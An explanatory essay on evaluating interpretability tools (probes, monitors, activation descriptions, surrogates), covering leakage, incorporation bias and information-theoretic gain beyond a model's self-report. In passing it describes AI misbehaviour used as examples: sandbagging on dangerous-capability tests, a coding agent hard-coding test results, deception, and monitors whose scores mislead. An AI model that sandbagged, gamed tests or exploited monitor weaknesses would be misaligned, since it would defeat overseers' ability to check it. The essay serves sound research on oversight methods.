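# Interpretability tools that read a model's own outputs: when high fidelity explains nothing new

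## What interpretability tools read and what they are scored against

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Its tools include small classifiers that look for a property in a model's internal numbers, systems that watch for misbehaviour, plain-English descriptions of internal states, and simple models that stand in for complicated ones. These tools are appealing partly because a model's own account of what it did may be incomplete or false. But some of them get nearly perfect scores by picking up, directly or indirectly, what the model has already written, so anyone who can read that text learns little from them.

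A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes text as input, such as a developer's instructions, a user's question and sometimes documents. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers per token into another, and these numbers are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and runs again. The output is whatever text or decision the model produces, including the visible reasoning (the "chain of thought") that many models write before they answer. The input and output together make up the transcript.

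In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) treat a model's computation as a chain of causes and ask which intermediate steps are responsible for which behaviour. In one of their examples, a model refuses a user's request. It may have relied on something like a concept of toxicity, or it may have reacted only to the mention of a particular demographic group. The refusal could be worded identically in both cases, but a model that relies on the concept of toxicity is much more likely to behave sensibly on new requests.

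If the user now asks why the model refused, the reply is a self-report, an output in which the model describes its own state, reasons or past conduct. The model produces it token by token, like any other text, and it may be accurate, but nothing in the process guarantees that. Every token the model writes also becomes part of its input, so activations late in a conversation contain information about what the model wrote earlier. A tool that takes in only activations can therefore still be reading the model's output.

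### Four kinds of tool

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a request is harmful. To build one, a researcher runs many labelled texts through the model, records the activations at some layer and fits the classifier to the labels. The probe's score is how well its predictions match the labels on texts held back from the fitting. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that because the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, a good score shows that the information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this by training models on data in which the property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes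 could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still classes probe results as correlational.

Monitors have a more practical purpose. They score a model's behaviour, or users' requests, for some property of concern, and they may read text, activations or both. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested monitors for catching users who seek help with cyberattacks. They compared probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that read the same prompts as text, counting how many harmless prompts each monitor flagged and how many attacks it missed. The best probes did about as well as the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8%, on to a language model gave a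 lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this type. They read only what the user wrote, so their scores cannot depend on Gemini's output. Other monitors do read the output. The evaluations in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) test how well such a monitor can predict properties of the model's actions.

An activation description is an account of a model's activations in ordinary language, written by a second language model called the verbalizer. One way to train a verbalizer is on questions with known answers. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question, had another model write questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, and trained the verbalizer to give those answers from the activations. The score is again agreement with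 labels, which here come from the instruction. A verbalizer given the activations at the instruction's own tokens could simply repeat the instruction, so Pan and colleagues sometimes withheld those activations and supplied only the ones from the question that followed.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without such labels. As their employer, Anthropic, puts it in *Natural language autoencoders*, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. They train a further model to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

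1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ squared error of always guessing the average activation)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score descriptions by how much smaller the error is when an activation is rebuilt from its description than when it is guessed to be the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and rebuilding gives 3, the score is 0.7. Their scores reached 0.6 to 0.8. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can contain enough to pick out an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. The objection is hard to dismiss, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not require the text's meaning to relate to the activation, and they found a substantial rate of false claims about the input. To keep the descriptions readable, they rely on how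 they initialise the two models and on a penalty for drifting from that starting point. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead scores descriptions by what a monitor can do with them, regardless of how plausible they look.

Surrogates are the oldest of the four in spirit. A surrogate is a simpler model that a researcher fits to imitate another model's decisions, in the hope that the simple one is readable. The best-known method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain one decision about a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the original model f on each, and fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

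Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of words still present in it, and π(z) is larger the closer the copy is to the original. The surrogate takes in the list of words and gives out an imitation of the model's decision, along with a readable weight for each word. Its score comes from comparison with the model's own outputs. This can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and the largest weights fell on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either.

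### Fidelity, accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy and fidelity are two of the usual scores, and they are easy to confuse. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines accuracy as how well a model predicts cases it has not seen, and fidelity as how well an interpretable model imitates the one it stands in for. For example, a bank might use a model to forecast which borrowers will repay, and an interpretable surrogate to imitate that model. If the surrogate forecasts 80 of 100 borrowers correctly, its accuracy is 80%. If it gives the same forecast as the bank's model for 95 of the 100, its fidelity is 95%, regardless of which borrowers repay.

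A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be inaccurate, because the model it copies may be inaccurate. If the bank's model is right about 60 borrowers in 100, a surrogate with 95% fidelity can be right about 65 at most. Even when the original model is good, a high-fidelity surrogate can be less accurate. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely approximated neural networks but predicted the data less well than the networks did, and in some cases less well than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Comparing outputs is still the common way to grade a surrogate. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explanations, lists 34 works under that metric.

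Probes and monitors usually output a graded score, and researchers often report their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how common positive cases are, so it is convenient for comparing tools but a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations will raise about 50 false alarms in every 1,000 conversations if only one of them is harmful.

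None of these numbers means much alone. Belinkov illustrates this with an invented probe result of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. The answer depends on what a simpler method would have scored on the same cases and on where the labels came from.

### Three roles for one output

A researcher studying an interpretability tool can use a model's output as the thing to be explained, as an input to the tool, or as the source of the labels that determine the tool's score. In the refusal example, the researcher may ask why the model refused, feed the text of the refusal to a monitor, or sort conversations into "refused" and "complied" and train a probe to tell them apart. Each use is ordinary, but when the same output fills two of these roles, a high score may carry no information about the model's internals.

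Suppose the probe reads activations from just after the model has written "I can't help with that", and the labels record whether it refused. The AUROC may well be 1, but the probe needs only the traces of those five words, and a text search for "can't help" would score about as well. This is leakage, which means that a predictor uses information about the answer that it should not have for the question at hand. Recording the activations earlier prevents this form of leakage. *Before the Choice* (2026) records them at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the model's first answer, but identifies another possible source of leakage. Its probe combines the activation with representations of the options it must choose between, and if those representations already contain clues, a good prediction may come from the clues.

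With surrogates, the model's output is by design both the thing to be explained and the label. A high score therefore shows that the surrogate imitates the model well, but two models can give the same answers while relying on different parts of the input. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues measured this at Meta in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026). They use "surrogate" more loosely, for any open model that stands in for a closed one. They gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation (1 would be perfect linear agreement) was 0.718 for the preferences and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions.

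For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation of the preferences was 0.66 over all questions, but among questions with the same correct answer it fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. Part of the higher figure therefore reflected only agreement on the answer. Šekrst and Geld make a general point about stand-in models: if two mechanisms give the same outputs in every test, a comparison of outputs must rate them equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the stand-in match nothing in the original.

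The output a tool is meant to explain can also be its input. A language model that reads a refusal before explaining it will usually write a fluent reason that fits it. Readers may find that reason convincing whether or not it played any part in the refusal.

Researchers can separate what a tool reads from what it is scored against. In the evaluations that *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses, the monitor gets the model's reasoning and some context about the task but not the final answer. In one evaluation, the monitor must predict whether the model will mislead the user or claim to have finished when it lacked necessary information, and a separate grader labels the final answer. A good score would show that the reasoning text helps predict the answer. Because the monitor still reads the model's output, the score would not show that it has privileged information, which can only come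 from inspecting the model's internals.

### Prediction, detection and explanation

How much an overlap matters depends on the researcher's aim. Predicting what a model will do, detecting a state it is in and explaining why it acted are separate aims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors in a similar way. Some check for a property of the output, such as cheating on a coding task, others for a step in the process, such as the use of a certain theorem in a proof, and others for an influence on the answer. The paper's example of an influence is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Only the reason for the wrong answers is alarming, since the answers themselves are harmless.

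A tool meant to predict a model's actions can legitimately read the model's outputs, as long as they are available before the action it predicts. If an agent's visible reasoning includes a plan to delete a company's files, a monitor that catches the plan in time has succeeded, even though a person could have read the same words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the goal of reading a model's reasoning as catching dangerous actions, and treats whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning as a separate question.

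Outputs can also be used to detect a model's internal state, provided they track it. A model that writes "this looks like a test" has given some evidence that it represents the situation as a test. It is hard, however, to find labels for the state that do not come from the model's own words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for models that registered a test without mentioning it. They had no direct record of the state, so they built inputs that should make it more or less likely and checked that their descriptions changed accordingly. The descriptions did change. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference, but add that it might be a response to artificial wording or benchmark formatting. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied numerical self-ratings and found that a rating often matched the probe for another concept more closely than the probe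 for its own. It advises against using such ratings as measurements unless they demonstrably track the state as it was before the question.

Explaining an output means identifying its cause, and reading the output is not enough for that, because different causes could have produced it. The usual test is to intervene inside the model. Mueller and colleagues describe the standard measure, the indirect effect. Researchers run the model normally, run it again with one internal component set to a value it would not otherwise have had, and take the difference between the results. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and replaced it with one for California,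 the model answered "Sacramento". They had found the features using a replacement model built to imitate Claude, so the result still depends partly on a stand-in, but they measured the effect of the change on Claude's own answer.

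## Leakage and how it produces near-perfect scores

Data analysts knew long before language models that a predictor can score well by finding a trace of the answer. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target, the quantity an analyst wants to predict, "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". An example in *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009), an earlier paper by some of the same people, shows why the word "legitimately" matters. A model finds that people who miss a lot of work are likely to be sick. The finding is true and the model will score well, but the missed days result from the sickness and come too late to help anyone predict it.

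Rosset and colleagues won two medical data contests, and leakage helped them in both. In one, which involved finding breast cancer in mammograms, they noticed that patients' identification numbers predicted the disease. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with less than 2% of those with higher numbers. This was probably because the organisers had merged data from several sources. The test data had the same pattern, so the usual precaution of testing on unseen patients could not expose the leak.

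The other contest was about pneumonia in hospital records. The organisers had deleted the diagnosis codes that revealed the answer, but the deletions left recognisable gaps. The winners estimated that the gaps alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than the runner-up's whole model. The winning model scored 0.88 with or without the feature the team had built from the gaps, apparently because their software had reconstructed the same information from other columns.

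### Three families of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into three categories. One is a failure to keep training and test data apart, for example when the same case appears in both, or when researchers use the combined data to choose features or fill in missing values. Another is a test set that does not represent the cases the scientific claim is about. For instance, a study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

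The remaining family, illegitimate features, matters most for interpretability. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A new patient without a diagnosis would not be taking them yet, and for a patient who does take them, the prediction is trivial. The drug is a proxy, a feature that stands in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this family further, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and takes knowledge of the subject to judge. They ask researchers to justify every feature they use, or at least every group of features.

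Leakage is common. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found errors in 294 papers, and every review reported leakage. They treat the total as a lower bound because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Of these, 156 came from a single review of 171 legal research papers, and their errors included illegitimate features.

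### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can change a conclusion. Political scientists had traditionally used logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors such as a country's income and population. Several recent papers reported that more complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers with a proper test and complete code and data. Four of them, all published in leading journals, contained errors, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models were superior.

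The table gives the scores of the best complex model and the best logistic regression in each paper, before and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. The scores are AUROCs except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

| Paper | Complex model: reported | Complex model: corrected | Logistic regression: reported | Logistic regression: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
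| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, the complex models had no substantial advantage in any of the four papers. In the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing. The software that filled them in had access to the column recording whether a war broke out, so the filled-in values contained information about the outcome. The papers by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang then reused a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in.

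The error in the paper by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen is closest to what happens with interpretability tools. They wanted to predict whether a country was in a civil war in a given year, but their predictors included other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress. They also included the estimated duration of the war, which was blank unless a war had begun. Their best model was right 99.0% of the time, which looked impressive because they compared it with always predicting peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. After Kapoor and Narayanan dealt with these proxies for the outcome, the model's accuracy was 97.4%. Predicting that each country would still be at war or at peace, as it was the year before, gave 97.5%.

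### A surrogate that reads the letter

Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 loan applications, approving 300 and declining 700, and then writes a letter to each applicant. One researcher fits a surrogate to the letters. Its single rule, "approved if the letter contains 'pleased to offer'", reproduces all 1,000 decisions. Another researcher fits a surrogate to the applications, which include incomes, debts and employment histories, and it reproduces 840. That is respectable but not impressive, since always answering "declined" would reproduce 700. The letter surrogate therefore has the higher fidelity, at 100% compared with 84%.

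Now an applicant who was turned down on an income of £30,000 wants to know whether £40,000 would have made a difference. Write the application as A, the decision as D and the letter as L. The model decides first and writes afterwards, so

D = f(A) and L = g(A, D)

The applicant is asking whether f gives a different result when the income in A changes from 30,000 to 40,000 and everything else stays the same.

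The researcher with the application surrogate can answer the question by changing the income and running the surrogate again. The answer may be wrong, because the surrogate got 160 decisions wrong and may have got others right by relying on something that tends to accompany income, such as years in the job. But anyone with access to the bank's model can check the answer by submitting the changed application.

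The letter surrogate does not take income as an input. If the researcher changes the income on the application but not the letter, the surrogate still returns "declined", whatever the bank's model would have decided. To find out what letter an income of £40,000 would have produced, the researcher has to run the bank's model on the changed application. That run already gives the new decision, so the surrogate is not needed.

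A reason in the letter doesn't help much. Suppose the letter says, "Your income is below our threshold." A more elaborate surrogate could extract that sentence, but it is a self-report by the bank's model, and extracting it doesn't test whether it is true. Deleting the sentence might change the surrogate's output, but it wouldn't change the bank's decision, which came before the letter.

A second bank could toss a coin for every applicant and use the same letter templates, and the same one-line surrogate would reproduce all of its decisions. The surrogate's perfect score is therefore compatible with any lending policy, including one that ignores income. Economists would call the letter a bad control in an analysis of how income affects approval, because the letter results from the decision.

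### How outputs reach a tool

Few researchers would knowingly give a surrogate the bank's letters. The model's output usually reaches a tool in less obvious ways, which even a careful researcher can miss.

**As an explicit feature.** The letter is the plainest case, but a tool can pick up the answer without a sentence that states it. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tried to separate true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with both, using six features of their wording, including length, hedging and the number of negations. None of the features depended on what the answer meant. Together they reached an AUROC of 0.715, which fell to 0.641 without the negation count. A truthfulness detector that scored 0.7 on this test might therefore be picking up little more than surface wording, such as the word "not". TruthfulQA supplies its own answers, but the answers a model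 writes can have telltale wording too. Explanations can also give away an answer through their form or what they include, which is known as encoding.

A probe that reads activations at or after the answer can pick up an answer the model has already written, as in the refusal example, even though the probe takes in no text.

Leakage can occur even when a researcher tries to cut the text before the answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a probe could predict whether a small language model would answer logic questions correctly. In earlier versions of the paper, Kirin cut each text at the line marked "FINAL ANSWER" and described the test as strictly pre-answer. Kirin later checked 1,557 answers and found that 871 (56%) stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning before that line. The probe could therefore have been checking an answer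 already in the text instead of predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

On a set of school mathematics problems, Kirin tried a stricter cutoff to keep the correct number from leaking, ending the text at the answer line or just before the number first appeared, whichever came first. But the label, which recorded whether the solution was right, depended on the same number. A correct solution might be cut off early, just before it reached the number, while a wrong one was more likely to run on to the answer line. Where the text stopped could therefore reveal the label.

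For a new test, Kirin generated logic questions and read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had given to its own words. Some of the probe's success may reflect the question's difficulty. On a second set of questions, those probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty cannot explain. So the probe does detect a signal before the model states its answer, although a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well.

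The safest way to avoid leakage is to read the activations before the model has written anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does this to test whether a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason. Its probe reads the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token of the prompt. The paper also randomises which answer is option A and which is option B, so the probe has to predict "yes" or "no" rather than a letter.

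Probes can predict hallucinations before a model answers without losing much accuracy. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compared probes that read the prompt with probes that read the finished answer, and the best early probe did about as well as the late one. But the early probe was trained on graded labels and the late one on yes-or-no labels, so the better labels may have made up for the earlier position.

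Even if a researcher keeps the output away from the tool, it can also leak in through the labels. Researchers now commonly have a second language model, the judge, read each transcript and score it for some behaviour, then train a probe to predict the score. Anything that misleads the judge will therefore affect what the probe learns.

*Value Probes* (2026) discusses this danger in red teaming, where researchers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Each conversation begins from a seed prompt written to draw out a particular behaviour. If the judge sees the seed, it may give a high score because the conversation is about the behaviour, even if the model never engaged in it. The judge's scores are the probe's targets, and the probe can match them by detecting the seed, which leaves traces in the activations throughout the conversation.

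The paper proposes several checks for leakage. One removes the seed from the judge's input and compares the scores. Another trains a probe on the seed alone, before the model has replied, and this probe should do no better than chance. The probe being evaluated must also work on conversations from seeds that were not in its training data.

When a tool relies on the same evidence as the judge that labels its test data, it can outrank a more accurate tool. Suppose a judge labels 100 transcripts, marking each as cheating if and only if the model apologises in it, and 20 of the labels are wrong. A probe that detects only apologies will agree with all 100 labels, while a probe that detects cheating perfectly will agree with 80.

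In medicine, this problem is called incorporation bias. Researchers measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test by comparing its results with a reference diagnosis that they treat as correct. If the test helped to set that diagnosis, the comparison makes the test look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of scans for detecting faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The study used neurosurgeons' decisions about whether to operate as the reference, but the neurosurgeons had looked at the scans before deciding.

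*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes an even more circular case. In all three studies, a field sobriety test was both part of the police examination under study and the standard for whether a person was impaired. The usual size of this bias is less clear. Pavlou and colleagues report an estimate that it multiplies the diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of a test's accuracy, by 1.4. The confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 2.8, so the data do not establish whether the bias raises or lowers measured accuracy.

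The same bias can favour a tool's competitor. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the older test used for comparison was also part of the reference diagnosis, which gave it an advantage. A probe can be at a similar disadvantage if its labels come from a judge that read the transcript and it is compared with a text-only baseline, which reads the same transcript but no activations. The baseline can reproduce the judge's mistakes, so the probe may look redundant even if it is right where the judge is wrong.

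Sometimes no independent standard exists. For that reason, Pavlou and colleagues consider the surgeons' decision a reasonable choice, provided the researchers acknowledge the bias. Research on deception in AI has a similar problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that calling a model "strategically deceptive" makes a claim about its beliefs and goals, and that researchers don't have enough cases where they can make that claim with confidence. A model may contradict what it said in another conversation because it is lying, because the new prompt changed what it believes, or because it is playing a role.

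One workaround is to label cases from the model's visible reasoning. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models but may not remain a complete solution. If a detector also reads that reasoning, or activations taken after it, its accuracy is little evidence that it has privileged information, even when the labels are correct.

A partial remedy is to have the judge assess each transcript twice, first without the passages that the tool reads and then with them. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol* describes a similar procedure in a study of a simple rule for diagnosing heart failure from a patient's sex, any previous heart attack and two physical signs. A panel of experts first makes a diagnosis without seeing those items or the result of the blood test also under study. The experts then see the rule's items and say whether they would change their diagnosis.

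Even with clean inputs and correct labels, a model's output can leak into an evaluation when researchers choose which cases to keep. Suppose a model lies in 100 of 1,000 conversations and, when questioned afterwards, confesses only to the 40 blatant lies. The researchers use those 40 as their examples of lying and discard every other conversation they cannot verify, including the remaining 60 lies. A probe that recognises only blatant lies would catch 40 out of 40 in their study but only 40 out of 100 in use. Although the probe never reads a confession, its score is inflated because the confessions determined which lies it was tested on.

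Doctors meet this problem when they give the definitive examination mainly to patients whose first test was positive, so the cases the first test missed are seldom found. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of heart scans that at first appeared to detect 98% of patients with coronary artery disease. After a statistical correction for who had received the definitive examination, that estimate fell to 65%, while the estimated share of healthy patients the scans correctly identified rose from 13% to 67%.

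Leaving out unclear results has a smaller but predictable effect. In studies of another heart scan, counting the unreadable images as errors gave an AUROC of 0.93, while the other ways of handling them, including dropping them, gave 0.96 to 0.99. Language models produce unclear results too. Kirin had to leave out about a quarter of the responses to the logic questions because they contained no answer that software could read, usually because the model had run out of tokens on a longer proof. That choice is defensible, but it means the scores apply only to reasoning that finished.

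### When a feature is legitimate

A feature counts as leakage if it would be unavailable, or if its use would not be allowed, when someone asks the question. Availability depends mostly on timing. For example, last year's sick days are already known and may be a good predictor of next year's illness. Whether a feature is allowed depends on the question's purpose, so the same piece of text can be legitimate for one tool and illegitimate for another.

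A coding agent might write "I'll hard-code the expected test results" in its visible reasoning. A monitor meant to catch cheating before the agent submits its work can legitimately rely on that sentence alone, and researchers can fairly count the catch in its score.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what inside the model led it to cheat, and offers an activation description as the explanation. The description is supposed to reveal something that the text does not. If the verbalizer has only recovered a sentence the model wrote, using activations recorded after the model wrote it, the researcher has learned nothing that a reader of the transcript did not know. The sentence may also be a poor account of the cause, in which case the description will be wrong in the same way.

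Timing can also rule out a feature for a monitor. An agent that deletes a folder may report the deletion afterwards. An auditor reviewing the records the next day can use that report, but a monitor meant to prevent the deletion cannot, and including the report in the monitor's test would inflate its score. Similarly, the letter surrogate would be an excellent way to restore the bank's record of its decisions if the bank lost it, and is illegitimate only as an account of how the bank decides.

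Kapoor and Narayanan draw a related distinction between engineering, where a model is part of a product, and science, where its performance is evidence for a claim. Engineers often look for leakage by testing a model on a small scale in real use. This would reveal the leakage in the blood-pressure study, because new patients would not yet be taking the drugs. But it would miss the problem in a tool that explains a model by reading its output, because new cases come with outputs too. The letter surrogate, for example, would also get the bank's next 1,000 decisions right.

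## What counts as information beyond the output

A surrogate model that reads a bank's decision letters can reproduce every decision, but someone who already has the letters learns nothing from it. A measure of what a tool adds should therefore give that surrogate a score of zero, however accurate it is. Conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory, does this.

### Entropy and conditional mutual information

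Entropy measures uncertainty. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, build it up from surprisal, which is −log p for an outcome with probability p. Unlikely outcomes have a high surprisal, and entropy is the average surprisal over all outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has less, because the result is usually the expected one. The surprisal is 0.152 for heads and 3.322 for tails, so the entropy is

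0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

Now suppose a researcher wants to know some state S of a model. The model has given a report R about it, and a tool gives a reading T. Write H(S|R) for the average uncertainty about S that remains for someone who has the report, and H(S|R,T) for what remains for someone who has both. The conditional mutual information is the difference:

I(S;T|R) = H(S|R) − H(S|R,T)

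The information a tool adds beyond the self-report cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed H(S|R), the uncertainty about the state S that remains after reading the report R. If S is a yes-or-no state with even odds and the report is right 99% of the time, even a perfect tool could add only about 0.08 bits.

If the tool computes T from R alone, the gain is zero. Anyone with the report could do the same computation, so the result leaves them as uncertain about S as before. This is true whether the computation is a plain copy, a search for one word or a large neural network, and adding random noise unconnected with S doesn't change it. Even a perfectly accurate tool can have zero gain, because if the report is always right, a copy of it is also always right but adds nothing.

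### A copy and an independent reading

Suppose a model takes an exam in 1,000 separate conversations with access to a leaked answer key, and uses the key in half of them. S is whether it used the key. Afterwards the model reports whether it did, and the report is right 90% of the time. A tool that repeats the report is also 90% accurate, but it adds 0 bits of information about S beyond the report itself.

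Another tool reads activations and is right only 80% of the time, but its errors are independent of the report's. In other words, it is no more likely to be wrong when the report is wrong than when the report is right. The conversations then divide like this:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report right | 720 | 180 |
| Report wrong | 80 | 20 |

The tool and the report agree in 740 conversations and are right in 720 of those, or 97.3%. They disagree in the other 260, where the report is right 180 times, or 69.2%. The remaining uncertainty is 0.179 bits when they agree and 0.890 bits when they disagree, which averages out at

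0.74 × 0.179 + 0.26 × 0.890 = 0.364 bits

The report alone left 0.469 bits. The less accurate tool therefore adds about 0.10 bits, while the more accurate one adds none.

The tool does not make the researcher's guesses more accurate, though. Where the tool and the report disagree, the report is still more likely to be right, so the best guess follows the report in all 1,000 conversations and is right in 900 of them, with or without the tool. A test that measured only accuracy would find no benefit. But the tool does help the researcher decide which reports to trust. A researcher with time to check 260 conversations would catch 80 of the 100 false reports by checking those where the tool and the report disagree, compared with about 26 by choosing at random.

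The tool's own accuracy doesn't determine the gain either. A tool that copies the report but flips one answer in eight at random is right in 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80% of conversations, the same as the activation tool, but it adds 0 bits. The report is right 90% of the time whether or not this noisy copy agrees with it. To tell the two tools apart, a researcher has to collect the report and the reading on the same conversations and check whether they tend to be wrong on the same ones.

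### Redundant, unique and jointly available information

The activation tool alone provides 0.278 bits about S, but it adds only 0.10 bits to the report. Those 0.10 bits may include information available only from the tool and the report together, so they are not necessarily unique to the tool, and the remaining 0.17 bits are not necessarily the amount the two share. Partial information decomposition, which *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits to Williams and Beer in 2010, accounts for this. It divides the information two sources provide about a target into redundant information, which both provide, unique information, which only one provides, and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together.

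*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) illustrates the idea with a detective and two witnesses to a theft. Both witnesses say the thief is a man, so that detail is redundant. Only one mentions glasses, and only the other mentions a striped shirt, so those details are unique. Neither witness can pick out the thief from the line-up, but the detective can by combining their accounts.

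*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives a numerical example, restated here with coins. The target is how a penny, a nickel and a dime landed, and an unrelated quarter has also been tossed. Source X gives the penny, the nickel and whether the dime matches the quarter. Source Y gives the nickel and the quarter. The penny is unique to X, the nickel is redundant, and the dime can be learned only by combining X and Y. Each is worth 1 bit. Y alone provides 1 bit about the target, which is the nickel. Y also adds 1 bit for someone who already has X, but that bit is the dime.

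In general, for a reading T and a report R,

I(S;T) = redundant + unique to T

I(S;T|R) = unique to T + jointly available

The gain beyond the self-report therefore leaves out whatever the report already gives and includes anything that emerges only when someone compares the two.

The exact split depends on how one defines the parts, and *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) notes that redundancy has been hard to define and compute. Under a common definition, from Bertschinger and colleagues in 2014, unique information is the smallest gain compatible with how each source separately relates to the target. On their own, the activation tool and the noisy copy relate to S in the same way, and the noisy copy adds nothing, so by this definition the activation tool has no unique information. Its whole 0.10 bits is available only from the tool and the report together,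 which makes sense because the benefit came from comparing them. A researcher deciding whether to consult a tool alongside a report needs to know only the total information the tool adds.

### The determinism problem

Access to a model's activations often gives a tool no information, in Shannon's sense, beyond what is already in the text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proved this for BERT, an early language model, under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT".

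Their proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that no computation on data can increase the information the data contain about something else. BERT computes its activations from a sentence, so the activations cannot contain more information about, say, grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations also cannot contain less, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the two amounts are equal. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, on this definition, looking for grammar in a model's activations makes no sense because the answer is known in advance.

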